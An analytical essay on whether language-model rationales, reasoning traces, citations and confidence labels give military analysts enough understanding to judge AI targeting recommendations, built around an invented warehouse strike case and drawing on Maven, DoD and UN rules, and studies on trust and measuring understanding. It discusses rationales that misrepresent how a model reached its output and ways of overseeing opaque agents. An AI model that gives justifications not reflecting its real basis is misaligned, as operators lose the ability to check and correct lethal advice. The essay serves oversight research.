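# Whether language-model explanations give military operators enough understanding to exercise judgment

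## The judgment operators must exercise and the explanations they receive

A military decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends options while a person formally decides. Armed forces have used such software for decades to plan flights, track supplies and do similar jobs. In the past few years, some of these systems have begun to include language models, which can go through reports, search databases and write a recommendation in ordinary prose with reasons. The operator is the analyst, staff officer or commander who must accept, change or reject that recommendation.

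Governments that have written rules on military AI expect operators to exercise judgment. A written explanation seems likely to help, since an operator who can read the reasons can presumably weigh them. How much it helps depends on what the explanation consists of and what the operator must judge.

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, by training it on a large body of writing and then on examples and feedback that favor useful answers. The same procedure produces both a recommendation and the sentences that justify it, and the program keeps no separate record of reasons.

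A language model on its own only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data sources, before it reports or acts. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes an agent as a model plus scaffolding, meaning tools, memory and planning loops. The surrounding software gives the model a question and a list of available tools. The model outputs a short command, such as a search of an intelligence database for a place name. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which then outputs either another command or a final answer. A decision-support system may contain one agent, many or none.

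### From data to the operator's screen

In an invented example, drones and satellites photograph the area around a warehouse on the edge of a town, some way behind a front line. A computer-vision model, a program that finds objects in images, draws a box around each object it labels as a military truck and attaches a score. An analyst may confirm or delete the label. The system mostly passes on the label with a time and a pair of coordinates, while the picture stays in an archive a few clicks away. The software also splits written reports from other units and agencies into passages and indexes them for searching.

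An analyst then types a request: which buildings in this district could hold ammunition? The agent's first search brings back passages about buildings there. The search tool ranks passages by how well they match the question and ignores their date, so the top result is a detailed description of the warehouse from an imagery report that is three years old. A second search returns this week's truck detections near the building, and a third returns a summary of intercepted messages. All of this goes into the model's text. The model generates a few pages of working notes and then the finished product. A marker appears over the warehouse on the analyst's map, with a recommendation to treat the building as an ammunition store, the words "high confidence", and a rationale of four sentences:

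> The building is surrounded by earth banks and a wide clear space, which are typical of ammunition storage. Military trucks have stopped there on four of the past six nights. An intercepted message from this month mentions a resupply point in the district. Together, these signs indicate an active ammunition store.

The first three sentences cite, in order, the imagery report, the log of truck detections, and the summary of intercepts. The fourth sentence is the inference, and it has no citation. The first sentence is in the present tense, although its source describes the building as it was three years ago.

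If the analyst accepts, the warehouse moves to a list of proposed targets and other software can start matching it with aircraft or artillery. The decision matters because, under the law of armed conflict, a warehouse is ordinarily a civilian object, which nobody may attack, while an ammunition store is a military objective.

The system has also narrowed the evidence before the analyst reads anything. The vision model labeled some vehicles and missed others, the search returned only some passages, and the four sentences draw on just part of those results. A human staff officer's briefing narrows the evidence too.

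### Maven Smart System

The best-known real counterpart is Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its lead integrator is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compiles much of the public information about the system. Its sources are official demonstrations, press reports, interviews from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and unpublished Palantir documents, and they vary greatly in strength as evidence.

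The strongest evidence concerns the interface. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user works on a single map that combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence and other feeds. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, which people can check. The user picks a target, compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and follows its effects on the surveillance feeds. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the assets, and none of these steps requires a language model.

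The evidence about the language models themselves is Palantir's own documentation, which lists generative AI among six baseline capabilities and names several tools that run on the company's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Maven Threads handles ad hoc analysis of documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organization's information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff build functions on top of language models without writing code. Because this documentation comes from the vendor, it is decent evidence that the tools exist but poor evidence of who uses them or how heavily.

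Most of what is known about the models' contribution to targeting comes from people who spoke to a reporter. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An anonymous official at the same agency credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed. News organizations have also reported that the military used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven in the war in Iran.

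It is harder to establish whether an agent inside Maven recommends actions as the warehouse agent does. Palantir's 2023 demonstration, in which an assistant proposed courses of action to an analyst, showed features the company was still planning. A company blog post from March 2026 provides better evidence. In one of its examples, an agent took in detections from drone sensors and generated insights and recommendations about possible next steps. The function therefore exists, at least in a vendor's showcase, but the post doesn't establish that targeting cells depend on it.

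The figure of roughly 80,000 users is extrapolated from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. CSIS also raises the possibility that AI agents write part of Maven's own code, but acknowledges that it has no public statement to confirm this.

In describing what Maven users see, CSIS mentions boxes, ranked assets and assistants that answer in natural language, but no written rationale, list of citations or confidence statement beside a recommendation. Maven may well provide these, since commercial agents commonly do, but the CSIS account does not confirm it. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its main evidence concerns manpower. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The passage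 CSIS quotes for this comparison gives no error rate.

The choice of model behind the assistants is also unsettled. Anthropic refused to give up contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreements to supply models for classified networks, but when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which of their models, if any, would be used in Maven. Explanations differ between models, so replacing the model could change what operators read even if the interface stayed the same.

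### What an operator may be shown

People use the word "explanation" for several things an agent can show an operator, and these come from quite different sources.

The rationale consists of the written reasons an agent shows the operator for its recommendation, such as the four sentences about the warehouse. It is short and polished, and the model generates it the same way it generates any other text.

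Before answering, many current models also produce a longer working text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. In the warehouse example, the trace might run to several pages and include a remark about the imagery report's age that is missing from the rationale. The operator may see all of the trace, part of it or none. Some developers show only a summary.

The software around the model, not the model itself, writes the log of steps. It records each search the agent ran, when the agent ran it, and which passages came back. The warehouse log would list three searches and perhaps eleven passages, of which the agent cited three. An operator can learn from the log what material the agent had available, including material it left out, but not what the model did with any of it.

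Source citations link a statement to a document that exists independently of the model. In the warehouse case, an operator who opened the first citation would see the imagery report and its date. In some systems the model writes the citation as part of its answer, and in others the software attaches it from the search results, so the possible errors depend on the system.

The confidence statement, which comes last, is a number or phrase for how likely the system is to be right. The phrase "high confidence" can have different origins. The model may have generated it only as a plausible phrase. The software may have run the question twenty times and counted how often the answers agreed. Or the phrase may reflect the vision model's score for the trucks, which has no bearing on what is inside the building. American intelligence analysts use "high confidence" for a judgment that rests on good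 sources, so an officer with that background may wrongly take the phrase as a sign that someone has reviewed the evidence.

### What the rules require

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must also be able to readily understand the interfaces. The directive sets no fixed level of judgment, and the quoted phrase dates from the original 2012 version, long before language-model agents existed. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, called the January 2023 revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

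The directive covers decision support only in part. Its stated purpose concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out potential targets to a person or rank them, so a decision aid that forms part of a weapon is covered. An agent that searches reports in a headquarters and suggests a building to strike is not obviously part of any weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such an agent should count as a weapon, along with the rest of the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. But it argues for updating the definition, which suggests that the present one does not clearly cover such software.

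According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for a modest revision of the directive's terms in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out in early September, and public reporting does not make clear whether a new version has replaced the one of January 25, 2023.

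Decision support fits better under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers military AI capabilities in general, not just weapons. Under its provision G, states should train the people who use these capabilities, or approve their use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training should let them make judgments that fit the context and should reduce automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the operator could have known. The provision covers understanding the system and judging how to use it, but does not address how to judge a particular piece of advice.

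The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have produced more detailed language for a narrower class of machines. A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from December of that year, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The warehouse agent is not covered because it does not engage targets. On September 4, 2026, the group's chair stated for the record that what counts is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, software that is connected to weapons and could complete the whole sequence alone might be covered even if its owners had bought it as decision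 support.

For the weapons within its scope, the December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should ensure that the weapons' capabilities and limitations are understood, through testing and evaluation and through guidance and training for operators and those in the chain of command. Testing and training take place before any particular recommendation exists. The draft also includes lines on understandable interfaces and automation bias.

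A later draft, from July 2026, came closer to addressing explanations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve that draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which refers to requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability for the operation and functioning of the weapons. That wording could be stretched to include the grounds for choosing a given target, but the ICRC links the requirement to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and so to whether a weapon's effects can be anticipated and limited.

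It is unclear how much of the July wording survived. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from September 3, the day before the group adopted its final report by consensus. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to delegates the following week. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a range of measures across a weapon's life cycle is based on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Türkiye had already stated its interpretation that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and that nothing in the report obliges a state to share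 source code or training data. In November the treaty's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

If the analyst looking at the warehouse had all the training these texts call for, they would know that the agent's searches sometimes return outdated reports, because testing can reveal that kind of weakness. But the analyst could not learn from the training that this recommendation relies on a three-year-old report, so someone would have to examine this case to find that out.

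Knowing an agent's general abilities is also less useful than knowing those of a radar or a missile. Nichols cites test records from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which one Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six. The same model failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Knowing that an agent handles hard problems well therefore gives an operator little information about whether it will solve an easy one.

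The older law of armed conflict does have a rule that applies to the single case. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States, which never joined the protocol, accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. This obligation concerns the warehouse, not the agent. An officer could go a long way toward meeting it by sending a drone over the building that afternoon, even without reading the agent's rationale. Reading the rationale carefully but leaving the imagery report unopened could fall short.

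## Understanding a recommendation and trusting it

An analyst who has read the four sentences about the warehouse may be ready to accept the recommendation without understanding it. Understanding a recommendation means being able to say what it is based on, what would change it and where it is likely to fail. An analyst who understood this one could say that the information about the earth banks comes from a three-year-old report, that a new photograph might overturn the conclusion, and that the agent's search tool tends to return old documents.

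Trust is a willingness to depend on a system, whether or not it is warranted. Reliance is how often the operator follows the system's recommendations. Researchers separated the two long before language models, while studying autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, with trust as only one of its causes. Someone may trust a machine but not use it because setting it up takes too long. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

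Understanding a recommendation, trusting the system that made it and relying on it don't always occur together. Suppose the agent has proposed 200 buildings over the past year and ground troops later confirmed 190 of them. One officer knows this record and accepts the warehouse without opening a source. This officer relies on the system and has good reason to trust it, but could not say why the building is on the list. Another officer knows the same record, opens the imagery report, sees the date and refuses, because trucks and a vague intercept are weak evidence without the earth banks. That refusal is correct on the evidence available, even if the warehouse later turns out to be full of shells. A third officer distrusts the agent and has had no time to examine the case, but accepts anyway because the commander wants a target list by evening.

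An explanation can increase trust without improving understanding. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati found in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that reasoning traces and after-the-fact justifications made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which may mean less trust. Their examples include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a navigation fault, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the machine can do, ideally for each function and situation separately. In the warehouse case, the truck labels may deserve a good deal of trust and the freshness of the search results very little, but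 the words "high confidence" over the whole recommendation hide that difference.

It also matters what the operator trusts the system to do. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people asking whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. Wood's example is a system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians. Likewise, an operator can't tell from the warehouse agent's 190 successes whether it ever checks for a school next door.

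### What there is to understand

An operator might understand the facts of the case, including what the building is, who uses it and how recent the evidence is. They might understand the system's general strengths and limits, such as the fact that its search tool ignores dates. Or they might understand what led the agent to this output. *Four principles of explainable artificial intelligence*, published by the American standards agency NIST, makes similar distinctions, with separate principles for supplying evidence or reasons, reporting correctly how the system produced its output, and operating only under the conditions its designers intended. A system could cite three genuine documents about the warehouse and still misreport what led to the recommendation.

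Of these, the facts of the case matter most for judgment. An officer watching soldiers unload shells at the warehouse door doesn't need to know anything about language models. But the system filters most facts before they reach the operator, so the operator needs to know its limits to know which facts to doubt. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, suggest that commanders look at the tasks a system is meant for, the data behind its conclusions and the way people interpret its outputs. In one of their examples, a model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

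The log and the citations largely show what material the agent had, and the operator needs this to know where to look. How the model weighed that material is far harder to learn, and it matters mainly for predicting the system and for cases in which nobody can check the conclusion any other way. Suppose the model proposed the warehouse mainly because the district's name appears in many old strike reports, and then generated the four sentences as justification. If the earth banks, the trucks and the intercept were all genuine and current, the officer could still judge the building on that evidence. But the model's reliance on the district's name could lead to a bad recommendation for the next building in the district, where such evidence might be missing.

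### Whether an attacker can act on opaque advice

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, takes a stricter view in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). A modern neural network reaches its output through millions of operations so unlike human thought that tracing them would not make them intelligible. Sullivan argues that this undermines three duties of an attacker.

The first duty is to distinguish military targets from civilians. This is hardest with civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. In such cases, a US Navy handbook calls for an "honest determination" based on all the relevant facts available. Sullivan doubts that commanders can make one if they don't know the basis of the system's output. The second duty is to weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack. That advantage changes with the wider campaign, and Germany's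 position is that it cannot be calculated in the abstract. If the software has already done some of the weighing, the commander cannot tell how. The third duty is to take precautions, including verifying the target. Sullivan thinks this requires knowing what information the recommendation was based on and how the system weighed it.

The best reply is that all three duties concern the attacker's own assessment. Opaque advice can prompt a lawful assessment, just as an anonymous tip can. An officer who receives a tip knows nothing of the informant's reasoning but can still check the building and weigh the likely harm to civilians. Sullivan's argument about verification also fails to distinguish the information behind a recommendation from the model's weighing of it. Lacking the information is a serious problem, but an officer who has it and can check it loses much less by not knowing how the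 model weighed it.

The argument is much stronger where the recommendation itself serves as the evidence. This can happen when there are too many targets to investigate carefully. According to Sullivan, Israeli officials credited a system called Habsora with raising the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day, and nobody can investigate 100 buildings a day as carefully as one. It can also happen when software marks a man as a fighter based on months of phone and movement records. There may be nothing to photograph, leaving the operator with only the software's assessment of those records. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of this problem, in which a probability replaces the qualitative judgment the law requires.

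Kwik and Van Engers (2021) reach a related conclusion in *Algorithmic fog of war*, that using fully opaque AI in weapons could violate the law of armed conflict, partly because nobody can foresee what it will do. They exclude purely digital decision-support systems from their analysis. Unpredictability is less of a concern with those systems because a person can still stop a bad recommendation before it has any effect.

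### Testing and familiarity in place of explanations

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system. Soldiers using it need to predict when it will and won't work, which they can learn from testing and training. For example, nobody needs explanations from an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. For opaque systems under human supervision, Wood argues that short explanations leave out the subtle factors behind a decision, while long ones require more time and technical knowledge than a soldier has.

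Some explanations also carry almost no information. Wood cites an example from computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an image classifier produced two heat maps for a picture of a dog. One marked the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other marked the evidence for a flute, and they looked nearly the same.

Wood's alternative is modeled on a soldier with a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but, after long training with it, can tell when it is about to misbehave, often better than an animal psychologist could. Older experiments that Lee and See review give this idea some support. A small unpredictable fault hurt trust more than a large constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. An officer who knows that the search tool ignores dates could keep using the agent and check the date of every imagery report, whatever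 rationale the agent gives.

In a rival tradition, trust depends on understanding. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust that begin with the operator forming an accurate mental model of the machine. But that model is meant for understanding and predicting the machine's behavior, and Wood's handler has something close to it, so the two views differ less than they seem to.

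The dog comparison gives a good deal of support to Wood's opponents. Wood distinguishes six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, and says that the reason for the sniffing determines what Wood has to do. If the dog has found food, which could be poisonous, Wood must put him on the leash. An owner who reasons this way is trying to understand why his dog is doing one particular thing, though he relies on experience and gets no explanation from the dog.

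The comparison also assumes conditions that operators of language-model agents often lack. A handler works with the same dog for years and sees at once whether it obeyed. But a vendor can replace the model behind an agent from one week to the next, and an analyst who rejects a building may never find out what was inside. Probasco and colleagues add that some early language-model products had no clear scope, with the same assistant identifying enemy units, analyzing intelligence, proposing plans and sending commands to vehicles. They expect operators to push such a system beyond the tasks its developers have tested unless firm boundaries are set, especially because it converses like a human companion. Wood, by contrast, wants operators to come to regard these systems as collaborators.

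Wood could rightly answer that these are reasons to build narrower agents and train people better, and that four sentences of rationale do not make an untested agent safe. But testing has the same gap here as in the rules on military AI. A record of 190 correct recommendations out of 200 does not identify the ten wrong ones, so someone still has to check each recommendation.

Wood's main historical case supports the same conclusion. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with an advanced combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood blames poor human-machine teamwork and a poor interface, not opacity. He is probably right that explaining the software's inner workings would not have saved the airliner, because correcting the crew's mistake would have required better use of the facts.

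### Human reasons are partly opaque too

Commanders have always acted on advice from people whose minds they cannot inspect. Kovite (2019), a US Army reserve lawyer, argues in *I, Black Box* that the advisers cannot fully inspect their own minds either, and cites psychology experiments as evidence. In one, people who had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but they said they thought of it because of the box or because their mother used it. In another, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the one they had rejected. They noticed the switch a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the reasons people gave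 for real and switched choices and found very few differences.

Kovite takes this as an argument for explainable AI. If software could report how it really reached a decision, people could correct it more easily than they can correct each other. Kovite's example of a human failure is the 2015 American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz. When the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians, the man on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. Kovite thinks a machine is unlikely to reason in a circle like this. That may be true of software that reports its real process, but a language model's rationale is not guaranteed to do so and can itself be circular.

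Psychological research also gives more reason to trust people's accounts of their own decisions than the detergent study suggests. Kovite grants that people accurately identify an influence when it was noticeable and they find it plausible that it affected them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which participants chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the process that a computational model inferred from the choices. Morris presents the results as a challenge to the theory that people have limited insight into how they decide. Carlson (2023) found that people's reports of their own motives predicted their behavior better than observers' guesses did, although people who fell short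 of their own standards were less than fully truthful. An intelligence officer's task of weighing trucks, earth banks and an intercept is more like comparing apartments than naming a detergent.

Even if Kovite is right that staff officers' reasons are mostly reconstruction, the agent would still need just as much checking, and a commander should check the officers' reasons against the evidence too. At Kunduz, checking again which building the crew was aiming at would have helped more than a perfect account of anyone's thinking.

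Wood and Kovite use the opacity of human minds for opposite purposes. Wood points out that people trust colleagues without reading their minds, and concludes that trust never depended on transparency. But a commander and a staff officer share years of training and a rough sense of the mistakes people make when they are tired or frightened. Nobody yet has a similar sense of the mistakes a language model makes.

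### Good options that nobody can follow

If operators may accept only what they understand, they will have to reject any good options an agent finds that people cannot follow. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that this loss will grow, because commanders will understand less of an AI's strategy the more creative it is, and an enemy may be willing to act on such strategies. They point to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took its 37th move in one game for a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Their military parallel is Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted disaster, but followed orders and saw the plan succeed.

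Vicksburg is an odd example of an unintelligible plan, because Sherman understood the plan and could say exactly where it was likely to fail. He thought it was wrong but went along because he trusted Grant. The example was also chosen because the plan worked, and plenty of other generals have ignored their supply lines and lost their armies.

Go is better evidence that machines can find strong moves people would reject, but it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times, whereas nobody can rerun a military campaign. An agent's good general record is also least useful for judging its strange options, since its rare brilliant ideas and its rare absurd ones may look alike to the operator.

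How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose following a good option gains G, following a bad one loses L, and refusing gains nothing. Following an opaque option is then better than refusing, on average, only if the probability that it is good exceeds L/(G + L). That threshold is low for a supply route where the worst outcome is a few lost hours. If the loss from a mistake is nine times the gain from a success, the probability must exceed 90 percent, and it must be the probability for options of this unusual kind. For an attack on a building, the duty to verify the target applies regardless of the expected gain.

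The argument also covers fewer cases than it first seems to. Many options are easy to check even though they are hard to find. A planner may have no idea how an agent came up with a route through a marsh, but can send someone to see whether the ground will bear trucks. The planner could still use that route if required to know what the option depends on, but not if required to follow the agent's whole search. Brilliance also matters little for questions of fact, such as whether a warehouse contains ammunition.

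For the options that remain, Hill and Blair propose relying on agreement between AIs instead of explanation. Several independently developed AIs would work on the same problem. The commander would receive only the recommendations on which they agreed, and humans would scrutinize any disagreements. Hill and Blair compare this to artillery, where crews fire only if separate calculations match.

If their errors are independent, three systems that are each wrong about one building in ten would all be wrong together about one time in a thousand. But if all three read the same outdated imagery report, they could all be wrong together one time in ten. Comparing two crews' artillery calculations has the same weakness, because crews with the same wrong coordinates will agree. The scheme also defeats its own purpose when only one system can find a good move, because the systems would disagree and the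 decision would go to a human who cannot follow the move.

Lawyers have tried to settle how to weigh a system's performance against people's understanding of it. Kwik and Van Engers (2023), in *Performance or Explainability?*, conclude that the law of armed conflict sets a minimum for each, and that performance should take priority once both minimums are met. This approach is sensible, but a commander would still need to know what the minimum for explainability is. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, an essay on transparency in military AI, notes that there are no clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand these systems.

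The conflict may be milder than either side assumes. Sullivan notes that opaque models may or may not outperform explainable ones. Lee and See point out that a simpler, less capable machine can sometimes be the better choice, because what matters is how well the person and the machine perform together. Suppose an opaque agent recommends striking 100 buildings and is right about 90, and its operators, unable to tell which, accept them all. A simpler agent is right about only 85, but its operators understand it well enough to reject ten of its 15 errors, along with two good targets. The opaque agent leads to 90 correct strikes and ten wrong ones, and the simpler agent to 83 correct and five wrong. The simpler agent is better if a wrong strike does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a correct strike does good.

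## Measuring whether operators understand

The comparison between the opaque agent and the simpler one depended on knowing how well operators understood each. Researchers can measure this in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same explanation.

### Rating one's own understanding

The easiest way to measure operators' understanding is to ask them about it. Around 1990, R. M. Taylor developed a standard questionnaire for aircrew, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them, what it means and what is about to happen. According to *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), participants make ten ratings, which combine into the score U − (D − S), where U is their rated understanding, D the demands on their attention and S the attention they have to give. Because participants rate themselves, a pilot who feels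 calm and well informed will score high even after missing a critical aircraft.

Studies of language-model explanations use shorter scales and have similar trouble. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people from university classes reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. Overall, participants preferred the format in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out. When a text contained a planted error, readers of this format identified the faulty step 57% of the time, compared with 95.5% for readers of plain step-by-step text. They also saw errors in 19% of the texts that had none, compared with 8% for step-by-step readers. The sample was small, so this second difference is about five people compared with two.

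The ratings had some value, since plain text also got the highest marks for being easy to understand. But a format that splits a problem into smaller ones was rated poorly for ease, even though readers found the faulty step in it about 90% of the time.

Outside judges have trouble with such scales too. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had raters score 240 model outputs from scenarios that included deciding whether to engage an enemy ship or retreat. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.10 for how well an output supports comprehension. The figure is rough because few pairs of raters scored the same outputs, but it's too low to base a trial on that scale.

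### Predicting the system's output on a new case

A stricter test is to have the person predict what the system will do in a case they haven't seen. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) traces this method to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim and a 2020 experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. In the warehouse case, a tester could describe a second building, with earth banks but no trucks, and ask the analyst whether the agent would propose that one too. The tester asks before and after showing the rationale, and credits the rationale with any improvement. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after comparison.

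In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) have people use a model's explanation to predict its answers in new cases, and let them respond "I can't tell". They score the explanation on how wide a range of cases it lets people predict and on how many of their predictions are correct. A correct answer can still mislead people about the model. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too, and will have been misled if it doesn't.

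Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. With the model's explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Participants always saw the explanation in the second round, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same question again. Even so, confidence ratings alone would have made the explanations seem much more helpful than the accuracy results indicate.

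The score also depends on which new cases the tester picks. When a new case changed only one quantity word, such as "all" to "some", participants correctly predicted 82% of the model's answers before seeing any explanation. A person can do well on such small changes by assuming that the model will give the same answer again. When the change overturned an assumption in the question, participants predicted 36% of the answers without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

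Understanding is even harder to test when the output is open-ended. Limpijankit and colleagues point out that nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, and the same is true of a proposed course of action for a brigade. A tester therefore has to ask questions with a few possible answers, such as which of three routes the agent will recommend.

An operator may also predict the agent well without being able to judge its advice. An analyst who has seen the agent list every building surrounded by earth banks will correctly predict which building it lists next. Wood's dog handler has this kind of skill. It is useful, but it may not come from the rationale at all, and the analyst can't use it to tell whether the next building holds ammunition.

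### Saying what would reverse the recommendation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a task in which a person sees a case, the system's output and an explanation, and has to say what would need to change for the output to be different. This task comes closest to testing whether operators understand what would change a recommendation.

An analyst might answer that a new photograph without the earth banks would take the warehouse off the list. To check, the tester would add such a photograph to the archive and run the agent again, perhaps 20 times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the agent still recommended the warehouse in 18 of those runs, the analyst would have correctly identified evidence that ought to matter but wrongly predicted its effect on this agent. The tester should score the analyst's judgment of the evidence separately from the prediction.

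Operators can easily cheat on this test, even unintentionally. They can answer "a report that the building is a school" without reading the rationale, because such a report would overturn almost any recommendation to strike. Asking for the smallest change that would overturn the recommendation makes cheating harder. Hong and Roth avoided the problem by making the changes themselves and asking only about the result. Their method makes answers easy to grade, but it can't show whether an analyst would have thought to ask how old the photograph was.

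### Finding a planted error

A tester can also add flaws to an explanation and see which operators notice. Robert Hoffman and colleagues included this "glitch detector" task in their 2018 list of measures for explainable AI.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 online workers this way. Each saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it and the model's explanation, and said whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69% of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations with no error, so some of the errors they caught were probably lucky guesses.

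The warehouse rationale is faulty because it omits the age of the imagery report. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in reasoning that models produced without tampering. A test that includes only contradictions and inventions would therefore overstate how well operators spot faults.

People who are asked whether an explanation contains an error will read it more carefully than an analyst with 30 recommendations to clear in a morning. Layout also affects how well people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact faulty step 85% of the time with an interactive diagram and 66% of the time with ordinary reasoning text.

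Passing the test shows that a person read the text carefully, but not that they understand the case. If whoever wrote the intercept summary mistook a food depot for a military resupply point, the rationale would faithfully repeat the error, and even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with it.

### Explaining the recommendation to a colleague

The US Army already uses a version of this test, the confirmation brief, in which a subordinate leader who has just received an order tells the commander what they take it to mean. Doctors use a similar check, called teach-back, when they ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words. An analyst could likewise explain the warehouse recommendation to a colleague with the screen switched off.

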